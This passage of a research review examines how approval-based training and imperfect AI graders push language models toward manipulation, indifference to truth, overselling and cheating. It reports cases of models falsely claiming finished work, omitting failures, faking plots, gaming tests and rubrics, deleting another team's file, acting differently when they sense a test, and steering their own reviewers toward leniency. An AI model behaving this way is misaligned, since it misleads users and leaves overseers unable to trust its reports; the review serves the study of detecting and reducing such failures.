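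Most real people would presumably not reward that, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated therapy users manipulable. The model learned to pick them out and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. In one demonstration, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The model gave sensible help with managing anger to the user whose stored profile suggested independence, but told the one whose profile suggested gullibility that the staff were weak and that the answer was to assert dominance.

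Such a small minority can be enough if the model flatters only them. Suppose harmful flattery raises the average rating by 0.5 among the 2% and lowers it by 0.5 among everyone else. Flattering everybody changes the overall average by 0.01 − 0.49 = −0.48, so training would eliminate it. Flattering only the 2% changes the average by +0.01. That gain is tiny, but nothing offsets it, and in those conversations the advantage is the full 0.5. A developer who watches average ratings would hardly notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the change as well.

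Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will grade it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues found safeguards less reliable than they had expected. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Screening the training conversations with another AI model helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying to subtler attempts to discourage users.

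The study demonstrates a fairly extreme learned behaviour, but the researchers wrote the manipulable users into the simulation. The results therefore don't show how many real users would reward such answers, or how easily a model could identify those users from their profiles. The evidence on intent is mixed. When the researchers let the model reason in a private scratchpad, some passages looked like strategic manipulation. More often the model made excuses for whatever training had rewarded, which the researchers compare to motivated reasoning in people.

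### Indifference to the truth

A model might say false things because training has confused it about the facts, or because what it says no longer depends on them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *Machine Bullshit*. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

The models came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which had trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants. The assistant could see a table of product features, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the better of two conversations right after getting the advice, before finding out whether the product was any good.

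In the later paper, the researchers varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. When the assistant had no information on whether the product had the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that it did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

To check what the model "believed", Liang and colleagues asked it about the same facts in multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between that probability and whether the model asserts the statement to the customer. The index is near 0 for an honest model, which has an *r* near 1, and also for a consistent liar, which always asserts the opposite of what it believes and has an *r* near −1. It approaches 1 when the model's claims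 are unrelated to its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after training, while the model's beliefs stayed largely intact. The model could still report the facts when asked neutrally, but it had mostly stopped using them when it talked to customers.

This finding is more specific than "the model learned to lie". A salesman who says yes to every question can mislead customers without planning to, because he is indifferent to the truth. The probability a language model gives a multiple-choice answer is also a rough measure of its belief, if it has beliefs at all. After training, the worst outcomes were associated with paltering rather than outright falsehood. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The estimated harm from each use of it nearly doubled.

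The effect was much weaker outside the shop. On 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistants, the four forms of bullshit the researchers tracked rose by about 8 to 10%, compared with 27 to 58% in the shop. An AI model labelled the answers, and human raters agreed poorly about which ones qualified, so these smaller numbers are less reliable than the counts of false product claims.

For their earlier paper, Liang and colleagues also tested shopping assistants on 200 real people. Half used the assistant trained on immediate approval, and half used a far more truthful one trained on feedback given after the outcome. The first group rated their assistant 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 once they knew what they had bought. They averaged −0.16 on a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and buying the wrong thing scores −1, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. The second group's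 first rating was almost identical, at 3.69. The deceptive assistant therefore fooled real buyers, but their first ratings gave it hardly any reward advantage over an honest one. The simulated customer may have rewarded optimism more than people do.

### Milder training and real ratings

Training on approval does not always produce such large changes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. They counted more misbehaviour after training in nine of ten comparisons. The most striking increase, 188.6% more disinformation on social media, was a rise from 1.7% of posts to 4.8% for one model. The other model's rate on the same task fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%, depending on the training method. Misrepresentation in the sales pitches stayed below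 3% throughout.

Training made only one pass over the preferred messages and raised audience preference by only a few percentage points. The gain carried over to people, who chose the trained model's product descriptions over the original model's 56% of the time. The small increases in falsehood are about what one would expect from so little optimisation in a setting where a pitch can improve in many honest ways.

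*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the newest large experiment, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two years after giving those ratings, 530 of these people talked to several models without knowing which was which, and they preferred the fine-tuned models to the original. The fine-tuned models were also wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. This shows that ordinary people's ratings push a model towards pleasing its evaluators, even when nobody is scripted to be gullible. It doesn't confirm the more alarming results, because a model can be sycophantic without saying anything false.

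Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated people ranked the models in roughly the right order overall, but they were much worse at predicting individual judgements and were far more alike than the real participants. These weaknesses are a reason to trust simulated studies more on the direction of an effect than on its size. They are a particular problem for claims about small, unusual groups, such as the manipulable 2%.

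Whether training increases sycophancy in a given case turns on a fairly simple condition, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived mathematically. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and a share *p* of the untrained model's answers endorse it. As training begins, that share changes in proportion to the covariance between endorsing the belief and receiving reward, which equals

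*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward of endorsing answers − average reward of the rest).

The share grows whenever the expression in the second bracket is positive. For that to happen, the agreeable answers among those the model already gives only have to score a little better on average. They might do so because they are warmer or better written, even if graders don't prefer falsehood itself. If graders on average reward corrections, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from growing.

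Some evidence suggests that the bracket is positive in practice. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. Users can notice flattery on that scale much more easily than a false report of success at the end of a long piece of work.

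## How do today's models behave on work that is hard to check?

Commercial models sometimes report success on long tasks they have not finished. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described many such cases, mostly from work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt's impression was that AI models were improving faster at making their output look good than at doing the work, especially where the work was hard to check.

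### What one heavy user saw

When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a large task with a loose specification, it usually left part of the task undone and then said it had finished. It typically gave a long list of what it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and left out or played down what was missing. The missing parts tended to be the trickier ones, where nobody could see at a glance whether the model had done them. In one small research project, which was to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" (the tendency of a language model that has learned "A is B" to miss that B is A), the model often skipped substantial parts without saying so.

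Such a failure can stay hidden, as it did in one programming job. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for a slow operation, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model wrote a plan that included testing the changes. It then wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. It didn't add any interruptions or do any testing. The existing tests still passed because they ran code the model hadn't changed.

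In its final message, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt spot-checked the result, it didn't work. The model didn't mention the gaps when Greenblatt asked how the new code worked, but when asked outright whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. Greenblatt then told it to delete the old versions and make everything asynchronous. It did only part of this, again without saying so, and needed several more prompts. A program that graded the work by running the existing tests would have given the first attempt full marks.

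The model often had the relevant information and didn't volunteer it. Once, it ran a script to set up some new computers, the script failed with error messages, and the model reported that the job was done. Another time, Greenblatt had AI models build a set of questions that should each have taken several steps to answer, but the questions gave away the answer to one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model displayed a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw, but it pointed the flaw out immediately when asked if there were any issues.

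Outright cheating was most common on very hard tasks that no program could grade cleanly, particularly when the cheat resembled a legitimate practice. A security researcher building an attack on a piece of software may reasonably simulate some stages while working on others, but models sometimes presented a mostly simulated attack as a complete success. On some sets of tasks like this, Greenblatt saw cheating well over half the time. This fits the algebra, in which gaming has its largest reward advantage on hard tasks.

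Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, but one of the essay's examples comes close. To stop the models from quitting early, Greenblatt required them to print a set sentence saying they had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist, and they sometimes printed it when it was false.

These observations come from one person, Greenblatt, who uses AI in unusual ways. Greenblatt often gives models research instead of ordinary software work, chooses tasks near the limit of what they can do, and runs agents for long periods without supervision. Someone who works closely with a model on typical programming would probably see much less of this behavior. Some people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less, although it was also less competent on loosely specified tasks. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete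 than the other Claude model and cheated more, but Greenblatt had started giving it different kinds of tasks, so the comparison is unreliable.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, by April 2027, and a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone by then. Both forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for the newer models as these tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling.

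### How often models cheat in tests

Developers measure some of this behaviour and publish the results in system cards, the documents they release with new models. One common test gives the model a coding task that can't be solved without cheating, and the model should say that the task can't be done. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on such tasks 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures don't show which model is more honest, because tampering with a test and making a false statement are different acts.

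*Reward Hacking*, a web summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how testers gave the model impossible tasks, both with and without an instruction not to cheat. Anthropic had not released this stronger model to the public when Greenblatt's essay appeared.

| Type of impossible task | Instruction | Opus 4.6 cheated | Mythos Preview cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
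| Coding | Not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer | None about cheating | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer | Not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better in every row, and the instruction not to cheat helped it more. But even with that instruction, it cheated on one in five impossible coding tasks. Greenblatt found that rate somewhat alarming, because Anthropic had presumably been trying to reduce it.

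Newer models have improved on the behaviour Greenblatt complained about most. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published an independent comparison of models from several developers. Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). They counted a model as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file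 that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in about half, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If each scenario ran five times, each model had 125 runs, and 0.8% is a single run. The order of the best few models could therefore easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and the worst is too large to explain that way. This gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan tests.

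Results on other tests are worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by an AI researcher who writes as peralice, tested the same two Claude models on an unfinished benchmark of environments that tempt a model to take a shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had hardly any effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

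Fable 5.2's explanations sounded so candid that they almost misled the researcher, peralice, as well. After skimming the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong. In fact the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what the solution did. It had also exploited flaws in a task from an established programming benchmark. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the dramatic improvement was limited to shortcuts that a model could recognise as shortcuts.

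Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, raises a similar doubt. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity and found that in 43% of the audit transcripts it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking, a falling rate of cheating in tests would overstate the improvement in ordinary use.

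### Comparing apparent and real value

Tests like these count only what their designers have recognised as cheating. Another approach is to take work that looks successful by some ordinary measure and find out how good it is.

*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared automated tests of AI-written software with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects, and 38% of its solutions passed the human-written tests. But reviewers who read the code found that none of it was ready to add to the projects. Its problems included poor documentation, inadequate tests of its own and low code quality. In a larger METR study in 2026, maintainers of such projects would have rejected about half of the test-passing solutions from somewhat newer agents.

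This needn't involve gaming. The tests checked only whether the code worked, and the model may not have known the project's other standards. Still, a developer who used those tests as the reward would give the model no credit for documentation or readable code. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the same problem with contractors, who have no time to be careful when they are offered a bonus for speed.

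People can also misjudge how much AI has helped them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer.

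The slowdown finding is out of date. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate from November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The programmers' mistake matters more here. They were experts who knew the code and had just done the work themselves, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. Using their opinions as a reward would have reinforced an assistant that was slowing them down.

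Research is harder to audit, but the limited evidence suggests the same pattern. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no report, whether written with this model or an earlier one, scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic said the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. A reader who didn't know the field would have trouble noticing either fault. The low scores may partly reflect a very hard task and a short deadline.

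Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, found cruder problems when using Claude to write a paper on high-energy theory. Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. Later, Schwartz asked for a plot with a band showing the uncertainty in the result. Claude decided that one source of uncertainty was too large and dropped it, then smoothed the curve. The plot looked great, but Claude had essentially faked it, and Schwartz concluded that every step would need checking.

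### Inability, incentives or unusual use

Inability may explain some of this behaviour. A model can lose track of its instructions during a long task, or fail to recognise that solving an easier problem instead is worthless. Greenblatt thinks inability contributed to several of the failures. But if inability were the only cause, models should also sometimes report failure when they had succeeded. Greenblatt almost never saw a model report that it might have done a poor job. When models did report failure, they tended to attribute it to something outside their control, and they often declared a task impossible when it probably wasn't.

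The models' answers to direct questions are also evidence against inability as an explanation. The model that had skipped the conversion to asynchronous code said so as soon as Greenblatt asked. It may have known all along, but the evidence isn't decisive because the question may have made it check for the first time.

In a cleaner test, researchers would plant good and bad news of equal importance in the command output an agent reads, then count how often each kind reaches the final report. An agent that is simply bad at writing reports should omit both kinds equally often. If an agent mostly omits the bad news, its reports are biased.

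Greenblatt mainly blames poor incentives in training. On hard-to-check tasks, graders may have rewarded models for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious, and for not disclosing that they had skipped them. Greenblatt also suspects that one safeguard may have backfired in the asynchronous job. Developers penalise models for altering tests, a common way to cheat, and models also lose reward when tests fail. The existing tests used the old functions, so the safest choice for a model trained this way was to leave them in place.

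Another possible incentive to stop early is the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. If a model exceeds this limit in training and fails the task, training will favour finishing sooner. Opus 4.5, which had a limit of 200,000 tokens, often declared a job done just before reaching it. Opus 4.6 has a limit of a million tokens but tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. If the limit is the cause, Opus 4.6 has learned a general habit of stopping early rather than a response to the limit itself.

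The small experiments on human approval support the incentive explanation, since Wen and colleagues found that models trained on true verdicts misled people much less than models trained on flawed ones. Greenblatt's observations alone can't establish it, because the parts that the models skipped were usually harder both to do and to check. To separate the effects of these two kinds of difficulty, researchers would need some tasks that are hard to do but easy to check, and others that are easy to do but hard to check. If incentives are responsible, models should skip more of the work that is hard to check, whether or not it is hard to do. A developer could run a better test, which outsiders can't run on a commercial model, by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and giving only one of them graders who know the ground truth.

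Inability and bad incentives can also combine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how these models wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. They clearly don't lack ability in general, yet they made the errors of judgement in the bacteriophage exercise. If graders can't reliably tell a new idea from a minor variation, the model they grade may never learn to do so either, and the bad training signal then appears as inability.

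The third explanation, unusual use, mostly accounts for who sees the problem. The reversal-curse project ran on Anthropic's standard coding tool with its default settings, and Schwartz was working with Claude closely enough to ask for individual plots, so the behaviour also occurs outside elaborate systems of agents. To learn how common the behaviour is, experts would have to audit a random sample of real sessions, including ones where the user was satisfied. Leaving agents to work alone on long projects is also becoming less unusual.

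### What customers notice

Misleading reports cost AI companies money, so they have good reason to fix the problem, but they mostly hear about the failures that customers discover. A customer will complain the same day if their new computers don't work, but may never complain about a polished market analysis with a bad argument in it, and may even recommend the product. Commercial pressure therefore does little to fix the failures customers don't notice, which are largely the ones a grader would miss too.

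Greenblatt expects the versions of the problem that are easier to notice and measure to improve fairly quickly, but is somewhat sceptical that commercial incentives alone will fix the rest. Much depends on the methods companies use. Collecting better labels for the parts of AI development that are reasonably easy to verify, or making models extremely good at raising measurable scores, could make the models commercially useful without improving them at hard-to-check work. Training methods whose benefits carry over broadly to other kinds of work would help far more, provided the models aren't scheming.

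Companies also tune their models against the limited measures of alignment they have, which can make improvement on those measures misleading. Improvement on a fixed set of tests can mislead too, because the tests get easier as models get better, while users move on to harder work, where overselling is more common. The results for Fable 5.2 fit this pattern, although they come from a quick study of a few environments. The model cheated much less through recognisable shortcuts but overclaimed about as much as before.

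Greenblatt thinks that by the time AI can fully automate AI research and development, the main problem is more likely to be poor work that looks good than blatant cheating. In this scenario, which the essay calls "Slopolis", the AIs themselves may not know that their work is poor. Having a second AI review the first one's work helped in Greenblatt's projects, but the reviewers sometimes believed the first AI's misleading reports.

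## Can AI graders and written rubrics tell real success from its appearance?

Few developers can afford to have an expert read every attempt a model makes in training, and open-ended work often can't be checked with a test instead. Many therefore use another AI model as the grader. This is quick and cheap, and it might lower *c*, the chance that a grader accepts a failure presented as a success. But an AI grader makes its own mistakes, and a model can learn in training to exploit them as readily as a person's.

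### How an AI model grades

In the simplest setup, the grader sees a task and either scores one answer or picks the better of two. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists known biases of such graders, which include favouring long answers, flattery and answers that describe themselves as good. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to train models with less human feedback, warns that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

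A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of narrower ones. Each criterion describes something an answer should or shouldn't contain, and has a weight. The grader decides only whether each criterion holds, and a formula turns its decisions into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weight of desirable features present + weight of undesirable features absent) / total weight

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for saying that the dose of medicine depends on the child's weight, 2 for plain language, and 4 for not recommending aspirin, which can harm children. It gives another 3 for telling the parent to call a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days and explaining why. One answer does everything except explain why, so it should earn 11 of the 14 points, a reward of 0.79. A careless grader that credits the half-met criterion gives it all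 14, a reward of 1.

Suppose the answer also recommends an ice bath, which is bad advice. No criterion mentions baths, so even a perfect grader would still give it 0.79. A more careful grader would correct the mistake about the doctor, but only a better rubric would penalise the ice bath.

### Graders that misapply the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, 19,800 scientific ones. Each prompt had its own rubric. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini, which is weak and cheap, or GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs much more to run.

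A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Its grades were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 13 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

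| Grader used in training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. The training still did some good; in medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 before slipping to 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate test with physician-written rubrics, the score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.316 and kept its gains. When the researchers repeated the weak-grader medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the answers were better, but the exploitation rate climbed by about the same amount.

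Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger grader reduces exploitation without eliminating it. That may slightly overstate the exploitation that remains. Even before the model was trained, the strong grader wrongly credited about 5% of all medical criteria. The untrained model met about 30% of its criteria, so roughly one credit in six was already wrong, close to the 15–21% that the researchers later measured. A flat rate looks more like ordinary grading error than exploitation. The weak grader's error rate rose during training, which is much better evidence of gaming.

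The strong grader matched medical and scientific experts about as well as the panel's members did on a separate set of answers that the experts had marked. Some of its disagreements with the panel could therefore be the panel's mistakes, although requiring all three models to reject a criterion makes this less likely.

The researchers sorted some 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size:

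- In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the grader accepted only some of them, as with the doctor's call in the fever example.
- In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer never stated, because the context implied it or because it was plausible.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic, or used a related idea, but didn't make the specific claim the criterion required.

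AI models sorted the mistakes, so the percentages are approximate. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. In all three kinds of mistake, the grader gives an answer credit for coming close to what the rubric asks, which is easier for a model to learn than meeting the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that can help a developer who has only the weak grader decide when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak grader's score kept rising until about the end. The method can show when a model has stopped learning to satisfy the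 rubric, but not whether the rubric is any good.

### Rubrics that leave out what matters

To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared medical answers from the model trained with the strong grader and from the untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when it did not.

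The graders without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. The overall rating fell by about a point. Answers grew from roughly 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

The rubrics' weights plausibly explain this. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and good formatting, and under 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. If an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points, adding it raises the expected score by half a point. If the sentence is false or irrelevant and no criterion covers that, the answer loses no points, so training favours adding it.

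A better grader can't solve this, because even a flawless one returns the score that the rubric specifies. It does help with the rest of the problem. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader instead of GPT-4o-mini at least halved the fall in overall quality in both subjects, but the untrained model still had higher overall quality.

These results have some weaknesses. No person chose between the answers. The researchers also told the graders without rubrics to count false claims and to mark down long lists with several errors. That instruction probably contributed to the preference for the shorter answers, though most people with a medical question would presumably want the same thing. Finally, the researchers did not rebalance the rubrics and train again, which would have tested their explanation directly. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give about 22% of their weight to avoiding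 faults, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, which fits the explanation but does not prove it.

The obvious fix, adding criteria that penalise falsehood, requires the grader to know whether every statement is true, which is the hard part of the original problem. A few of the rubrics already had such a criterion, for example that the answer contain no medically incorrect statements. Checking whether an answer mentions dehydration is much easier, which probably helps explain why rubrics contain so many items of that kind. Heavier penalties also increase the advantage of saying very little. In the fever example, a blank page would earn 4 of the 14 points because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

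Other methods make an existing rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step and scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. Removing 30–50% of them worked best, and a stronger grader then gave the models higher scores on unfamiliar tests. This method can't add a criterion that the original rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in rubrics before training, as a complement to safeguards during training.

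### Reviewers that trust the write-up

An answer to a medical question contains everything the grader has to judge. After a long project, however, an AI reviewer may also read the agent's own account of what it did, and a misleading account can change the verdict. In projects that Greenblatt of Redwood Research ran, reviews were reasonably accurate on fairly straightforward work when Greenblatt asked for criticism and told the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions. On harder projects, reviewers often noticed cheating but understated how bad it was and overstated how much the agent had achieved.

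Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless Greenblatt told them to look for it and named the kind to look for. Even then, a persuasive write-up occasionally convinced a reviewer that the work was sound when the agent had cheated in exactly the way he had described. Agents also talked reviewers out of valid objections by calling missing work a documented limitation, leaving it for the future, or citing time limits that didn't exist.

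In one case, Greenblatt had several agents try to raise the same numerical score and had another model describe and merge their approaches. One agent had blatantly cheated. The merging model's description included enough detail for a careful reader to work this out, but didn't point out the cheating. When Greenblatt asked, the model immediately reported it. A grader's prompt can therefore matter as much as its ability, and developers may not know in advance what kind of cheating to ask about.

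Reviews also depend on who writes the reviewer's prompt. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. A developer can avoid this by not letting the agent control those instructions.

Redwood Research reports that runs in which the AI cheated and oversold its work achieved less but looked better, so reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poor guides to progress. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately if the system running it had already used periodic reviews to decide what to work on. No training took place, but choosing work that pleases one reviewer can select for faults that the next reviewer also misses.

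Greenblatt estimates that prompts and checks adapted to the particular problem resolved about 80% of one fault and 50% of another, and thinks a general-purpose system would have done worse. These estimates come from one user and concern reviewers applied to models that had finished training. They still suggest that an AI grader used in training should inspect the files, logs and test results itself and treat the agent's summary as a claim to check.

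### Shared blind spots

Asking several AI models for a second opinion helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

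Such agreement directly corrupts grading, because a grader that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those closely related to it. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

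Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much a panel's agreement is worth. If *n* graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much statistical evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Their main panel consisted of five small open models, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten graders were worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5.

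Stronger graders shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes three graders worth about 1.4. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single grader. (Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, accurate graders will all appear to err together.)

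Changing the type of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper, faster kind of grader called a decision model and found that ordinary language models made nearly all of its confident errors too. A panel's vote can correct only the errors that its members don't share. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) therefore warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI can produce false confidence.

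A different model can still catch some errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They then calculated a surprise score from the probability the second model gave each token. The score is 2 if every token gets a probability of one half, and 100 if every token gets one hundredth. A high score suggests that the first model made a mistake, even if it was confident.

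On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time. Using the first model's own uncertainty instead gave 59%, where chance is 50%. The second model didn't need to be much more capable, and some of the best results came from models of similar size but different families. The method failed when the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. For one pair of models, it did worse than chance on trivia questions.

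These findings are compatible with those on shared errors. Two models that choose the same wrong option 60% of the time still differ in the other 40%. Gorbett and Jana also used small models, which tend to have less in common than frontier models do. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and small open models. The errors differed partly because the small models made many more of them. Combining eleven graders of both kinds gave the most independent evidence, but on one dataset their majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models from different companies.

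All of this evidence comes from short questions with known answers and models that weren't being trained on the verdicts. If developers used the surprise score as a reward, a model could most easily get a high reward by writing whatever the second model would predict.

### Training against an imperfect grader

A bias in a grader does little harm until the model being trained learns to exploit it. Wang and colleagues studied this by adding chosen biases to an AI grader. They scored each answer against a rubric and added a bonus if it had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the model began to exploit the bias.

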